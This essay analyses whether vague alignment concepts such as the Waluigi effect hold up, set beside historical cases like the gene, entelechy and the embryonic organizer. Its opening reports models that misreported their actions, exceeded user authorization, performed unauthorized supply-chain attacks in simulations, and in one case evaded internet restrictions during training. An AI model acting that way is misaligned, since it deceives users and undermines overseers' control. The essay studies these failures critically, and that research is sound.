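Nobody appears to have published a test that meets all these conditions, so people have relied on less direct evidence. In March 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that capabilities were still improving exponentially, perhaps at a faster rate than before. He also thought that more capable models were better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules.

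If he is right, this counts against the claim that alignment techniques stop working as capabilities grow. But he drew his graphs to illustrate his impressions rather than plotting data, and he didn't separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. He also thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the increasingly important work people give AI, and he lists dishonesty among the remaining problems.

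Barak also offers some evidence about whether people can intervene. He thinks that people alone can no longer supervise models reliably, but that developers can use models to monitor other models because developers haven't seen much scheming or collusion. He warns that if models did start to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. His good news therefore depends partly on models not already being good at hiding their aims.

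*Alignment is not solved* reports a more specific improvement in Anthropic's models. Agentic misalignment, which is harmful conduct by models acting with some independence, fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. Anthropic had created training data to address this problem, so the result shows that developers can fix a known failure and that the fix can last for several models. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to train against. The essay says that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce.

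OpenAI had a less encouraging result in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

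The decision is evidence against any rule that each new model will be better aligned than the last. It fits the idea that capability can improve without a matching improvement in alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment failed to generalize, because a model that has learned not to give up may go beyond its instructions for that reason alone, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. The news reports don't include failure rates or details of which tasks caused the problem. OpenAI found the problem before release, which is evidence against the claim that people won't notice in time, but only for problems that its tests could detect.

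A test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to interpret. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The newer model may have been more willing to carry them out, or the older ones may have been less able to. Telling which would require comparing the models only on attacks that all three could carry out.

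Mint also describes an incident that bears on whether people can intervene. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. People noticed and intervened, so the incident doesn't support the claim that they can't. But developers could track how long such responses take. The claim would become more plausible if agents could do more harm before being stopped, either because they got faster or because the delays got longer.

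## What the Waluigi effect predicts and what experiments found

Nardo's 2023 post on the Waluigi effect makes several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others, so researchers have to choose which claim to test.

### Nardo's argument

A model trained to continue internet text will often answer a question correctly, because correct answers often follow questions online, but it will also repeat popular misconceptions. People can usually get better answers by describing a smart, honest and helpful character and then having the model write that character's reply. Nardo adds that too much praise makes the answers worse, because a character with an IQ of 9,000 would be fictional, and supposedly brilliant people in fiction often make stupid mistakes.

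On this view, a model's output is a weighted mixture of what many possible characters would write. Each new line of text raises the weight of the characters who were likely to have written it and lowers the weight of the rest, roughly according to Bayes' rule. Nardo's example is a prompt that introduces a chatbot who hates croissants. Some of the weight goes to characters who really hate them ("luigis"), and some to characters who are hiding a love of croissants ("waluigis").

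Nardo gives three reasons why describing a trait would bring in its opposite. First, rules tend to appear near violations, so if a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing them. Second, it takes a lot of information to specify what politeness is, but very little more to say whether a character is polite or rude. A prompt or a training run that has picked out "polite" has therefore already supplied most of the information needed to pick out "rude". Third, stories conventionally give heroes an opposite.

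Nardo then argues that a model can switch from the good character to the waluigi but not back. A villain can pretend to be good for many chapters, but a good character rarely has a reason to behave badly. A polite answer therefore fits both kinds of character, while a rude one fits only the waluigi. In published transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Nardo found cases where it turned hostile and none where it became friendly again.

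Nardo expected RLHF to leave deceptive characters in place, because they behave well while people are rating them, and thought it might even make chatbots worse. As evidence, Nardo cited experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models given more RLHF were more likely to express worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. But a helpful character might well want to keep running, so this preference isn't the opposite of helpfulness. Bing's chatbot is also a doubtful example, because one commenter mentioned speculation that it had received little or no RLHF, in which case RLHF could not have made it worse.

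The post therefore contains at least three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Giving a model a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.
2. Once the opposite character has appeared, the original one doesn't come back.
3. In a long enough conversation, the switch is bound to happen.

Popular usage has blurred the meaning of "Waluigi effect". According to *Waluigi Effect*, a copy of Wikipedia's former article on the subject, the term first referred to hostile answers that models gave when people asked about fictional villains, and later came to cover almost any chatbot that "goes rogue". An October 2025 notice on the article states that someone nominated it for deletion and editors agreed to merge it into "AI alignment" instead, where the effect now has a paragraph. The merger was a decision about where to cover the topic, so it isn't evidence about whether the effect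 is real.

### Long conversations and limited memory

The third claim is the easiest to check, because it follows from Nardo's own picture of the model only under certain assumptions. Suppose a conversation starts with a 10% chance that the character is a hidden opposite, who behaves well on 95% of turns, and a 90% chance that it is a good character, who always behaves well. After *n* good turns,

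*P*(hidden opposite) = (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9).

In this example, the chance that the character is secretly bad starts at 10% and falls to 3.8% after 20 good turns and about 0.07% after 100. Each good turn is slight evidence against the hidden opposite, so a switch becomes less likely the longer the conversation goes well. The chance of ever seeing a lapse can't exceed the initial 10%, however long the conversation lasts.

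Nardo reasoned that a switch must come eventually because it could happen at any turn and would be permanent. Commenters pointed out that this reasoning left out the accumulating evidence, and Nardo conceded that switches aren't inevitable.

Other commenters defended the original conclusion by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Good behavior early in a conversation stops counting once the model can no longer see it. Suppose the model draws the character again each time, with odds that depend only on the most recent turns. The starting odds are the same as before.

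| Turns the model can use | Chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 13% |
| All of them | 10% |

With a memory of 20 turns, the chance of a hidden opposite never falls below 3.8%. The chance of a lapse therefore stays at about 0.2% per turn, which adds up over 1,000 turns. With a memory of 100 turns, the result is almost the same as with perfect memory. Current models can read far more text at once than those of early 2023, so if this explanation is right, spontaneous switches should have become rarer. One participant in the discussion thought that switches came too soon for limited memory to be the whole cause. Another had never seen a switch and suspected that people had picked out the most striking examples.

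Limited memory can also undo a switch. If the hidden opposite still behaves well on 95% of turns after its first lapse, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 turns are all good. If they are, the lapse has dropped out of the model's memory by the end of them, and the good character is as likely as it was before the lapse. The commenter who argued that models get stuck made the extra assumption that a character misbehaves on every turn after being exposed, which may be true of some villains.

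The second claim depends on how often a good character misbehaves. If it never does, a single lapse rules that character out for as long as the model can see the lapse. But suppose good characters misbehave on one turn in 1,000, perhaps as a joke. A lapse then multiplies the odds of the hidden opposite over the good character by 50, and 78 good turns would cancel this out. One lapse would still count for much more than one good turn, but the switch would be reversible.

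One commenter pointed out that fiction has plenty of good characters who seem bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, which is a reason to expect some reversals. Nardo agreed that the mixture would include some of these characters but guessed that they would have little weight. Another commenter used Nardo's method to get one harmful answer from ChatGPT, but it went back to behaving like an ordinary assistant when asked for more. The commenter admitted that this wasn't a rigorous test. It is still a counterexample to a supposedly permanent switch, unless the assistant that came back was also a waluigi in disguise, a possibility Nardo raised. But if a return to good behavior can always be a disguise, no conversation could count against the second claim.

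### Formal versions

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues treated a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. They proved that, under their assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make the behavior more likely. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it doesn't prevent this. They also suggested that RLHF might make a model more vulnerable to such prompts by making its good and bad components easier to tell apart.

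Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the bad component starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and each sentence of a hostile prompt is three times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. It then takes seven sentences to make the bad component more likely than the good one. Now suppose training makes the bad component ten times rarer but also more distinct, so that each sentence is five times as likely under it as under the good one. It then takes only six sentences. The model would misbehave less in ordinary use, but a hostile user could bring out the bad component with a shorter prompt.

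This could plausibly make Nardo's first claim true, but it depends on the numbers. If each sentence were still three times as likely under the bad component after training, the user would need nine sentences, and training would have helped. The proof also applies to any unwanted behavior, whether or not it is the opposite of what developers trained for.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a theorem about opposites. They describe a model as a blend of components, each of which assigns its own probability to every possible outcome *o*:

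*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × ... × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ,

where the weights β add up to 1. One component is Luigi. Another component opposes Luigi if it tends to favor the outcomes that Luigi disfavors. The theorem concerns what happens when Luigi's weight rises but the behavior of the whole model hardly changes. Something must then cancel out Luigi's extra influence. Either other friendly components lose weight or opposed ones gain it.

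Suppose Luigi and Waluigi push the model's behavior one unit each in opposite directions, and a neutral component doesn't push it at all. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.1 and the overall push may change by at most 0.02, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.08, and the neutral component's weight must fall by the sum of the two increases. If the overall push may change by 0.1 or more, Waluigi's weight doesn't need to rise.

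The theorem therefore applies only when the model's behavior changes less than Luigi's extra weight alone would change it. Lee and his co-authors justify this limit partly by noting that developers often penalize a model during fine-tuning for moving too far from its original behavior. But developers who train a model to be polite want it to become more polite, and they would presumably set the penalty loosely enough to allow that. If so, the theorem no longer implies that a Waluigi must grow.

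The paper also highlights a case in which Waluigi is the only opposed component and no friendly or neutral component loses weight. It concludes that Waluigi's weight must rise if behavior stays close enough to the original. These conditions can't all hold, because the weights add up to 1. If Luigi gains weight and no other friendly or neutral component loses any, Waluigi's weight has to fall. The general theorem still holds, but it requires some other component to lose weight.

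Lee and colleagues caution that their components need not correspond to any persona that people would recognize, or to any identifiable part of a trained network. They ran no experiment. They call the Waluigi effect an "empirical phenomenon", but two of the three sources they cite for it are Nardo's post and a wiki entry.

Their second theorem is that, for a fixed limit on how much a model may change, developers can reduce bad behavior further by first bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes experiments with a related method, in which researchers use a prompt to elicit a trait during training so that the model shows less of it later, without the prompt. In one toy experiment, researchers trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Depending on which trait the prompt elicited,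 the model learned to write either ordinary Spanish or English in capitals, though the training answers included no examples of either.

The researchers speculate that models learn only what they don't already predict. If a prompt already accounts for the Spanish, only the capitals are left to learn. This explanation doesn't involve opposites, and English isn't the opposite of Spanish. So when a trait weakens after researchers deliberately elicit it, they can't assume that a hidden opposite is responsible.

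### What the experiments measured

Several groups have since studied how a chatbot's character changes, but they mostly weren't testing Nardo's claims. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues had two copies of a model hold long conversations about 36 personal themes taken from a psychology experiment on people. They ran 20 of these conversations for each of nine models, and used personality questionnaires and topic analysis to check whether the model's identity stayed consistent. They concluded that larger models drift more, and that giving a model a persona may not prevent it.

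The results on twelve personality scales are less tidy. The largest LLaMA 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, stayed consistent on only one scale, compared with four for each of the two smaller ones. Both Qwen 2 models stayed consistent on eleven, although one is ten times the size of the other. Neither GPT model stayed consistent on any. Model family seems to have mattered at least as much as size on these scales. Personas also had mixed effects. The largest LLaMA model was consistent on six scales when it played outgoing, goal-oriented characters, but on only one when it played emotionally sensitive ones.

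These experiments show that a chatbot's apparent personality can shift without anyone trying to change it, but not that it shifts towards its opposite. In the main comparison, Choi and colleagues gave the models no persona, so there was no assigned trait to reverse.

Emergent misalignment looks more like the Waluigi effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers. When the researchers kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security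 class, the broad misalignment did not appear.

Betley's group trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it became bad in other ways. This fits the idea that models learn whole characters, since changing the user's request affected only what the code implied about the assistant. But the experiment didn't test Nardo's first claim, that training a model to be good makes the bad version easier to reach. A supporter could argue that years of work had gone into making GPT-4o a good assistant, and that the insecure code only had to reverse the result. To support that, the researchers would have had to show that the reversal is easier in a model that has had more training to be good.

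In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced the same broad misconduct in models that had received no safety training, so the misconduct doesn't depend on developers first teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. This counts against the strongest form of the supporter's reply, though not decisively, because these models had still learned to be helpful assistants.

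The same researchers compared the models' internal signals before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They found several patterns of activity, called directions, that corresponded to misaligned personas and could be strengthened or weakened. The most influential one, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. Such a character could be a stock villain learned from that text rather than an inversion of the assistant. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior. The bad persona was therefore not hard to remove through training, although Nardo's claim that switches run one way is about conversations.

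In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers started from a written description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and had a model answer questions under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They used the average difference between the model's internal signals in the two cases as a direction for the trait. Adding this direction to a model's internal signals made it show more of the trait, and subtracting it made the model show less.

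This result seems to support Nardo's point that a trait and its opposite differ by little more than a sign. But the method finds each direction by contrasting a trait with its absence, so it would place the two at opposite ends of a line in any case. The result also doesn't show that moving a model towards one end makes the other end easier to reach. The researchers found that pushing a model towards a bad trait during fine-tuning could keep it from acquiring the trait, much as in the experiments with Spanish and capitals.

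*The Assistant Axis* (2026), also from researchers at Anthropic, comes closest to showing what lies opposite a chatbot's usual character. The researchers computed a direction for each of 275 roles in three open models and found that the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. Models tended to drift away from the default assistant in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature, and models that had drifted were more likely to behave harmfully.

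If the Waluigi effect were the main cause of such drift, the far end of the axis should be a rude, dishonest and unhelpful anti-assistant. When the researchers pushed models far in that direction, the models often spoke in a mystical, theatrical style instead. The axis was also present in models that had only learned to predict text, where it separated roles such as consultants and coaches from spiritual ones, so assistant training didn't create the whole contrast. These findings are good evidence that chatbots have a usual persona and can leave it. They count against the idea that models generally become the opposite of that persona when they leave it, though a user who deliberately asks for the opposite may still get it.

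### An experiment that would decide it

None of these experiments compared how easily people could bring out the opposite of a trait before and after training a model to have it. A reader of Nardo's post suggested a rough version of this test in 2023, asking whether GPT models trained with RLHF showed more Waluigi-like behavior than raw ones. That comparison alone would be hard to interpret because, as another commenter pointed out, fine-tuning also makes models better at following unusual instructions, including instructions to misbehave.

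Researchers could deal with this by training two copies of the same model for the same amount of time, one to be polite and the other to have a trait with no obvious moral opposite, such as giving short answers. They would then give both copies a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit rudeness and another designed to elicit dishonesty. Suppose each set works 30% of the time on the copy that gives short answers. If the polite copy is rude 45% of the time and still dishonest 30% of the time, its training has made the opposite of politeness easier to reach, as Nardo claimed. If both figures are 45%, the training has made the model easier to corrupt in general. If the polite copy is rude only 15% of the time, Nardo's claim is false for this trait.

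Variations on the experiment could distinguish between Nardo's explanations. Researchers could train one polite copy only on polite answers, and another on the same answers plus a rule against rudeness. If models learn that rules appear near violations, the second copy should be easier to make rude. They could also test traits that have opposites but aren't associated with heroes or villains, such as a preference for warm colors over cool ones. If the effect appeared with politeness but not with colors, that would support the storytelling explanation, while an effect with both would support the argument that an opposite takes little extra information to specify.

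Researchers would need to check that each copy had acquired its trait and showed it without being prompted, since the inoculation experiments suggest that a model may not learn a trait that its training prompts already explain. They would also need to give people the same amount of time to search for new prompts against each copy, because a fixed set of prompts might happen to work better on one copy.

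The claim that models switch only towards the bad character needs a separate test. After bringing out rudeness in the polite copy, researchers could continue with ordinary questions and count the turns until it became polite again, then do the reverse with a copy trained to be rude. Several commenters on Nardo's post proposed exploiting the effect by training a model to be bad and then flipping it to good. If training any trait makes its opposite easy to bring out, the rude copy should be easy to make polite, but it shouldn't stay polite if switches last only in the bad direction.

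## Vague concepts in biology that were vindicated or abandoned

Nobody knows yet whether the mesa-optimizer, the sharp left turn and the Waluigi effect will be vindicated or abandoned, but biologists know what became of several vague concepts of their own. A measurement vindicates such a concept if it confirms the central claim and the concept's users would have accepted it as a test. The gene met this standard within a few years. Entelechy, a supposed non-physical agent that guides an embryo's growth, never came close to meeting it. The embryonic organizer took almost 70 years, many of which biologists spent using a test that couldn't identify what they were looking for. Comparing these cases shows how they differed before anyone knew the outcomes, but three famous cases can't show how often vague concepts succeed.

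### The gene

When Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909, botanists and breeders already knew that many traits pass to offspring in regular proportions, as Gregor Mendel had found in peas. Johannsen described the new word as "fully free from every hypothesis", as translated in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilhelm Ludvig Johannsen*. According to the geneticist Portin, he wanted people to treat genes as units for calculation. They could cross two plants, count the offspring with each combination of traits, and use the counts to predict the results of the next cross.

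In a 1910 lecture, Johannsen dismissed as speculation the idea that particles in the chromosomes, the threadlike structures in a cell's nucleus, carry particular parts of an organism's inheritance. Within a few years, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University had strong evidence for something close to that idea. Geneticists could still use the word "gene" after rejecting Johannsen's opinion because he had kept it out of the definition.

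Morgan had also doubted that chromosomes carry heredity, and published his objections in 1910. Later that year, his experiments with fruit flies changed his mind. Some traits passed to offspring together more often than Mendel's rules predicted, and Morgan explained this by suggesting that their genes were on the same chromosome. Paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments when reproductive cells form, which is called crossing over. In 1911, Morgan proposed that the farther apart two genes are on a chromosome, the more often crossing over separates them.

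Thomas Hunt Morgan gave his data to an undergraduate, Alfred Sturtevant, who worked out the order of the genes that night. After further experiments, Sturtevant published the map in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913). He counted 1% of crossing over as one unit of distance, according to the National Academies Press memoir *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*.

Suppose crossing over separates genes A and B in 5% of offspring, and B and C in 3%. If the genes lie on a line, crossing over should separate A and C in about 8% or about 2% of offspring, and a third cross shows which is right.

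| Crossing over between A and C | What it means |
|---|---|
| About 5 + 3 = 8% | B lies between A and C |
| About 5 − 3 = 2% | C lies between A and B |
| 15% | No order on a line fits |

The sums are not exact, because chromosomes can exchange segments twice between A and C. The second exchange puts A and C back together, so the breeder detects neither. If the two exchanges were independent, both would happen in 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15% of cases, and the observed figure would be 8% − 2 × 0.15% = 7.7%. For neighboring intervals of 30% and 25%, the same calculation gives 40% instead of 55%.

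Sturtevant also checked whether the exchanges were independent. According to *Genetic Interference*, crossing over between the genes for yellow body and white eyes occurred in 1 of 69 cases without a crossover in the next interval, but in only 1 of 441 cases with one. One exchange therefore made another nearby about six times less likely.

Two of Sturtevant's six factors never separated, so he gave them the same position. Five positions make ten pairs, but a line through them has only four intervals. After he had used four recombination frequencies to place the genes, the other six could have contradicted the map, but they broadly fitted it. In the 1930s, geneticists confirmed the order under a microscope, using the visible bands on giant chromosomes from fly larvae.

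Biologists used the concept of the gene for about 35 years before they knew what genes were made of. They could make predictions with it from the start and measure distances between genes from 1913. In 1944, Oswald Avery's group showed that DNA could transfer a heritable trait between bacteria, and James Watson and Francis Crick described DNA's structure in 1953.

According to Portin, geneticists from the 1910s to the 1930s held that the gene was the smallest unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function. They expected a test for any of these to identify the same unit. Better measurements later showed that they had been using one name for several things.

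Seymour Benzer found in the 1950s that tests based on function, mutation and recombination identify different units as the gene. He studied a small region, called rII, in the genes of a virus that infects bacteria. Viruses with a mutation there can't grow in one strain of the bacterium, but two different mutants can sometimes grow if they infect the same cell, because each supplies what the other lacks. The mutants fell into two groups, and only mutants from different groups could grow together. Benzer's *On the Topography of the Genetic Fine Structure* (1961) therefore describes the region as two adjacent units of function. But each unit contained many sites where a mutation could occur, and recombination could separate these sites.

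Benzer gave each kind of genetic unit its own name and test. A "cistron" is a unit of function, a "muton" is the smallest part that can change to produce a mutant, and a "recon" is the smallest part that recombination can exchange. This is close to what Bridgman demanded, but Benzer could do it only because geneticists had used the looser concept of the gene for 40 years.

Benzer (1959) also tested whether the parts of a gene lie on a line, using yes-or-no questions, such as whether two parts touch, instead of distances. Many of his mutants had lost a stretch of the region, and a cross between two of them could produce normal virus only if the missing stretches didn't overlap. If four stretches overlapped in a ring, with each touching its two neighbors but not the one opposite, they could not all lie on a line. His results fitted a line. Geneticists had given up the idea of one smallest unit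 for every purpose, but they had kept the central claim that organisms inherit separate factors that people can track and locate.

### Entelechy

The concept of entelechy also began with a good experiment. In 1891, according to *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*, Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea-urchin embryos and found that each grew into a whole larva. This contradicted Wilhelm Roux's conclusion that each cell already contained the plan for its own part of the body. Roux had killed one cell in two-celled frog embryos and found that the other developed into half an embryo.

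Roux replied that cells need some way to heal after an injury, such as being shaken apart in Driesch's experiment. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Jesse McClendon resolved the apparent conflict between the results from the two species in 1910 by repeating Driesch's result with frogs. In Roux's experiment, the dead cell had stayed attached and inhibited the growth of the living one.

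Driesch had first proposed a physical explanation for his larvae. As the textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909) describes it, the egg consists of similar particles that all point the same way as the egg. Any piece that isn't too small can become a whole once its particles line up again. Similarly, cutting a bar magnet in half produces two smaller magnets, each with two poles.

Driesch later decided that no physical mechanism could fully explain development, because a machine with specialized parts doesn't become two complete machines when someone cuts it in half. He called the nonmechanical thing that he thought must direct development entelechy, a term from Aristotle. Bolduc (2023) describes it as a nonspatial organizing agent that drives the organism towards a goal. But Driesch could rule out only the mechanisms he could think of, and nobody at the time knew how cells control one another's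 development.

Entelechy had no location, size or quantity, so it could not be measured. In December 1913, the British zoologist Ernest MacBride complained about this kind of theory in *Nature*. Bolduc quotes his view that a biological theory is valuable for "its fruitfulness in connecting facts and in leading to the discovery of new facts". By that standard, Driesch's theory was not useful, even though he had found an important fact.

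Driesch had always divided his sea urchin embryos from top to bottom, so every piece contained some of each end. Swedish biologists later separated the top half from the bottom half and found that the top half did not become a normal larva. This result counts against Driesch's idea about particles, which implied that any large enough piece should recover, but not against entelechy, which gave no reason to expect either result. Believers in entelechy therefore had no particular reason to try separating the top from the bottom.

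No experiment refuted entelechy, and biologists eventually stopped using it because it was of no use in their research. They kept Driesch's discovery that an embryo can make up for missing parts, which they now call regulation, and researchers have found much of the mechanism in frogs. Two groups of cells on opposite sides of the embryo release proteins with opposing effects, and how much each group makes depends on the signals it receives. When half of the embryo is gone, the remaining cells can adjust their output until the whole pattern returns. The historian Jonathan Harwood has criticized treating vitalists like Driesch as misguided losers, and on this question Driesch had identified a problem that took biologists about a century to solve.

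### The organizer

Hans Spemann's term "organizer" referred to a piece of tissue that researchers could cut out and move, though it sounds almost as purposeful as "entelechy". Philbrick and O'Neil's *Spemann-Mangold Organizer* dates the main experiment to 1921, when Hilde Mangold carried it out as a doctoral student in Spemann's Freiburg laboratory. She and Spemann published it in 1924.

Mangold took tissue from the upper lip of the opening where cells move into a young newt embryo, and transplanted it to a different place in an embryo of another species. *Developments in Embryology* explains that the two species differed in color, so she and Spemann could tell which cells came from the graft. According to Kim, in *The Spemann Organizer*, the graft mostly became notochord, the rod that runs along an embryo's back. The surrounding host cells, which would normally have become something else,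 formed a second set of nerve and other back tissue, producing a conjoined twin.

The color difference showed that the graft had changed what the neighboring tissue became. If the whole twin had come from the graft, the experiment would have shown only that transplanted tissue keeps growing. Other laboratories could repeat the experiment, so the claim that one region influences the rest was testable from the beginning, although how it did so remained vague.

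In the 1930s, biologists began looking for the chemical responsible for the organizer's effect. They placed candidate substances next to embryonic tissue that could still develop in several ways, and checked whether the tissue became nerve tissue. Dead organizer tissue still worked, which suggested that a chemical was enough. But Johannes Holtfreter found that some tissues that had no such effect when alive gained it after he killed them. Different groups proposed lipids, oleic acid, nucleic acids, proteins and sterols. Even methylene blue, a synthetic dye, had the effect.

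Anyone could follow this procedure, but a positive result was very weak evidence that a candidate was the embryo's own signal. Suppose one candidate in 100 is that signal, and it tests positive 90% of the time. If 5% of the other candidates also test positive, a positive result raises the probability that a candidate is the signal from 1% to about 15%. If 60% of the others test positive, the probability rises only to 1.5%. Researchers who use probes to look for plans in a language model have a similar problem.

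In 1936, C. H. Waddington, Joseph Needham and Jean Brachet suggested that the organizer's active substance might be present throughout the embryo but active in only one region. This was a plausible explanation for why dead tissue from other regions had the same effect as the organizer. It also made the search harder, because finding a substance outside the organizer no longer counted against that substance being the right one. The chemistry remained largely a mystery until the 1980s, and some biologists wondered whether organizer molecules existed at all. Søren Løvtrup and colleagues wrote in 1978 that hardly anything except the philosopher's stone had been searched for more intensely.

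In 1992, William Smith and Richard Harland found the answer through genetics. They treated frog embryos to stop the structures of the back from developing, then injected them with RNA copied from many genes at once. When a batch restored the missing structures, they divided it and tested the parts until they had a single gene, which they named *noggin*. Earlier researchers had tested only whether a substance could produce the effect, and a dye could pass that test. Smith and Harland could also check whether the embryo made the substance in the right place, and *noggin* was active in the organizer itself.

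Other researchers identified a second organizer protein, chordin, in 1994, and showed in 1996 that it binds to and blocks a protein called BMP-4. BMPs cause cells in the embryo's outer layer to become skin, and without that signal the cells become nerve tissue. The organizer therefore works largely by blocking a signal to become skin, whereas biologists had been looking for a substance that makes cells become nerve tissue. So many unrelated substances may have passed the old test because anything that disrupted the skin signal could have had the same effect.

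The organizer also turned out to control less than its name suggests. It forms from cells that have themselves responded to two signals from material the mother put in the egg, according to the abstract of a 1997 review by Harland and John Gerhart, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *Embryology History*.

Later work confirmed and explained Spemann and Mangold's central claim that a particular region causes its neighbors to build a body axis. A critic could still say that biologists vindicated a different concept from the one they started with, which is true of the supposed nerve-forming chemical. Many developmental geneticists regard the new results as strengthening the older science, and Sander and Faessler (2001), in *Introducing the Spemann-Mangold organizer*, still call the organizer a key concept in their field.

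The charge of misdirected effort is also partly fair. Better reasoning would not have found the answer in the 1930s, when nobody could have cloned *noggin*, but it might have persuaded researchers to stop testing more substances once a dye had worked. Still, the historian Fässler credits the search with starting the biochemical study of embryos in the 1930s and 1940s, though he describes decades of neglect before interest revived.

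The morphogenetic field, another concept from the same period, declined and returned in a similar way. A field is a region of the embryo whose cells together form a structure such as a limb, and can often still do so after some are removed or rearranged. Embryologists could map a field by moving tissue around, but they couldn't explain how its cells acted together, and the idea lost influence as biologists increasingly explained development through genes. In the 1970s, Lewis Wolpert's concept of positional information, the idea that cells develop according to their position, became more influential.

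*Resynthesizing Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (Gilbert, Opitz and Raff, 1996) argued for bringing back the morphogenetic field as a major unit of development. By then, researchers could see the same families of genes, such as *wnt*, at work in separate regions of many embryos. Genetics, which had helped to push the field aside, now provided a way to study it. This is a weaker case of vindication than the organizer, because Gilbert and colleagues were proposing an interpretation of these findings, and other biologists could accept the findings without using the concept.

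### What separated the gene from entelechy

In 1913, when Sturtevant published his map and MacBride criticized Driesch, nobody had seen a gene or an entelechy or knew how either one worked. Both concepts explained results that other laboratories had repeated, so the quality of the original experiments would not have been enough to show which concept was sound and which was empty.

The two concepts differed in what their users had to predict. Johannsen claimed almost nothing about what genes were, but anyone who used them to explain a cross had to accept definite predictions about the proportions of offspring. Driesch made the bold claim that entelechy was outside space, but he accepted almost no predictions about what an embryo would do next.

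The two concepts also differed in how their proponents could explain failed predictions. When Sturtevant found less crossing over between distant genes than his map implied, he attributed the shortfall to double exchanges. This explanation was testable because it implied that the shortfall would grow with distance and that a third gene between the other two would reveal the double exchanges directly. If a piece of an embryo failed to become a whole larva, Driesch could have said that entelechy lacked suitable material, but that would not have helped him predict what the next piece would do.

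These differences mattered more than a cautious name. "Organizer" describes a function, as "mesa-optimizer" does, and the term survived because biologists agreed on which tissue it meant and what should happen when they transplanted it. The closest equivalent experiment for a mesa-optimizer would be to replace a network's goal while leaving its planning intact.

By the same logic, a biologist in 1936 had good reason to keep the concept of the organizer, because the transplants could have failed and still gave a definite result. But the chemical test had come out positive for so many unrelated substances that there was little reason to try another.

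## Vague concepts in psychology that were vindicated or abandoned

Psychologists have also spent decades working with concepts that nobody could define precisely. One researcher searched for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, for more than 30 years without finding it, but neuroscientists can now activate one in a mouse. The cognitive map began as an explanation of how rats behave in mazes and later gained support from recordings of single brain cells. Ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs down with use, was much easier to test, but after hundreds of tests it now has the weakest support of the three.

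### The engram

The German zoologist Richard Semon coined "engram" in 1904. He made up new words for memory because he thought the everyday ones carried misleading associations. McDermott recommended the same precaution to programmers some seventy years later. *The Mneme* (Semon, 1921), the English translation of Semon's book, defines an engram as a lasting but mainly dormant change that a stimulus leaves in the "irritable substance". Semon used "irritable substance" to mean any living tissue that responds to stimulation, not only the brain.

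Semon proposed that everything a person experiences at one moment leaves a single connected engram, and that when part of the situation returns, it can revive the rest. For example, someone who heard a song by the sea might remember it when they smell the sea again. Schacter, Eich and Tulving (1978), in *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory*, credit him with asking how people retrieve memories at a time when few researchers were interested in the question.

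Semon refused to guess what the physical change was. Some critics therefore accused him of vitalism, the belief in non-physical life forces that Driesch defended, and a later vitalist accused him of crude mechanism. Semon replied that he could easily have drawn engrams as tiny particles packed together, but that he preferred "an honest note of interrogation".

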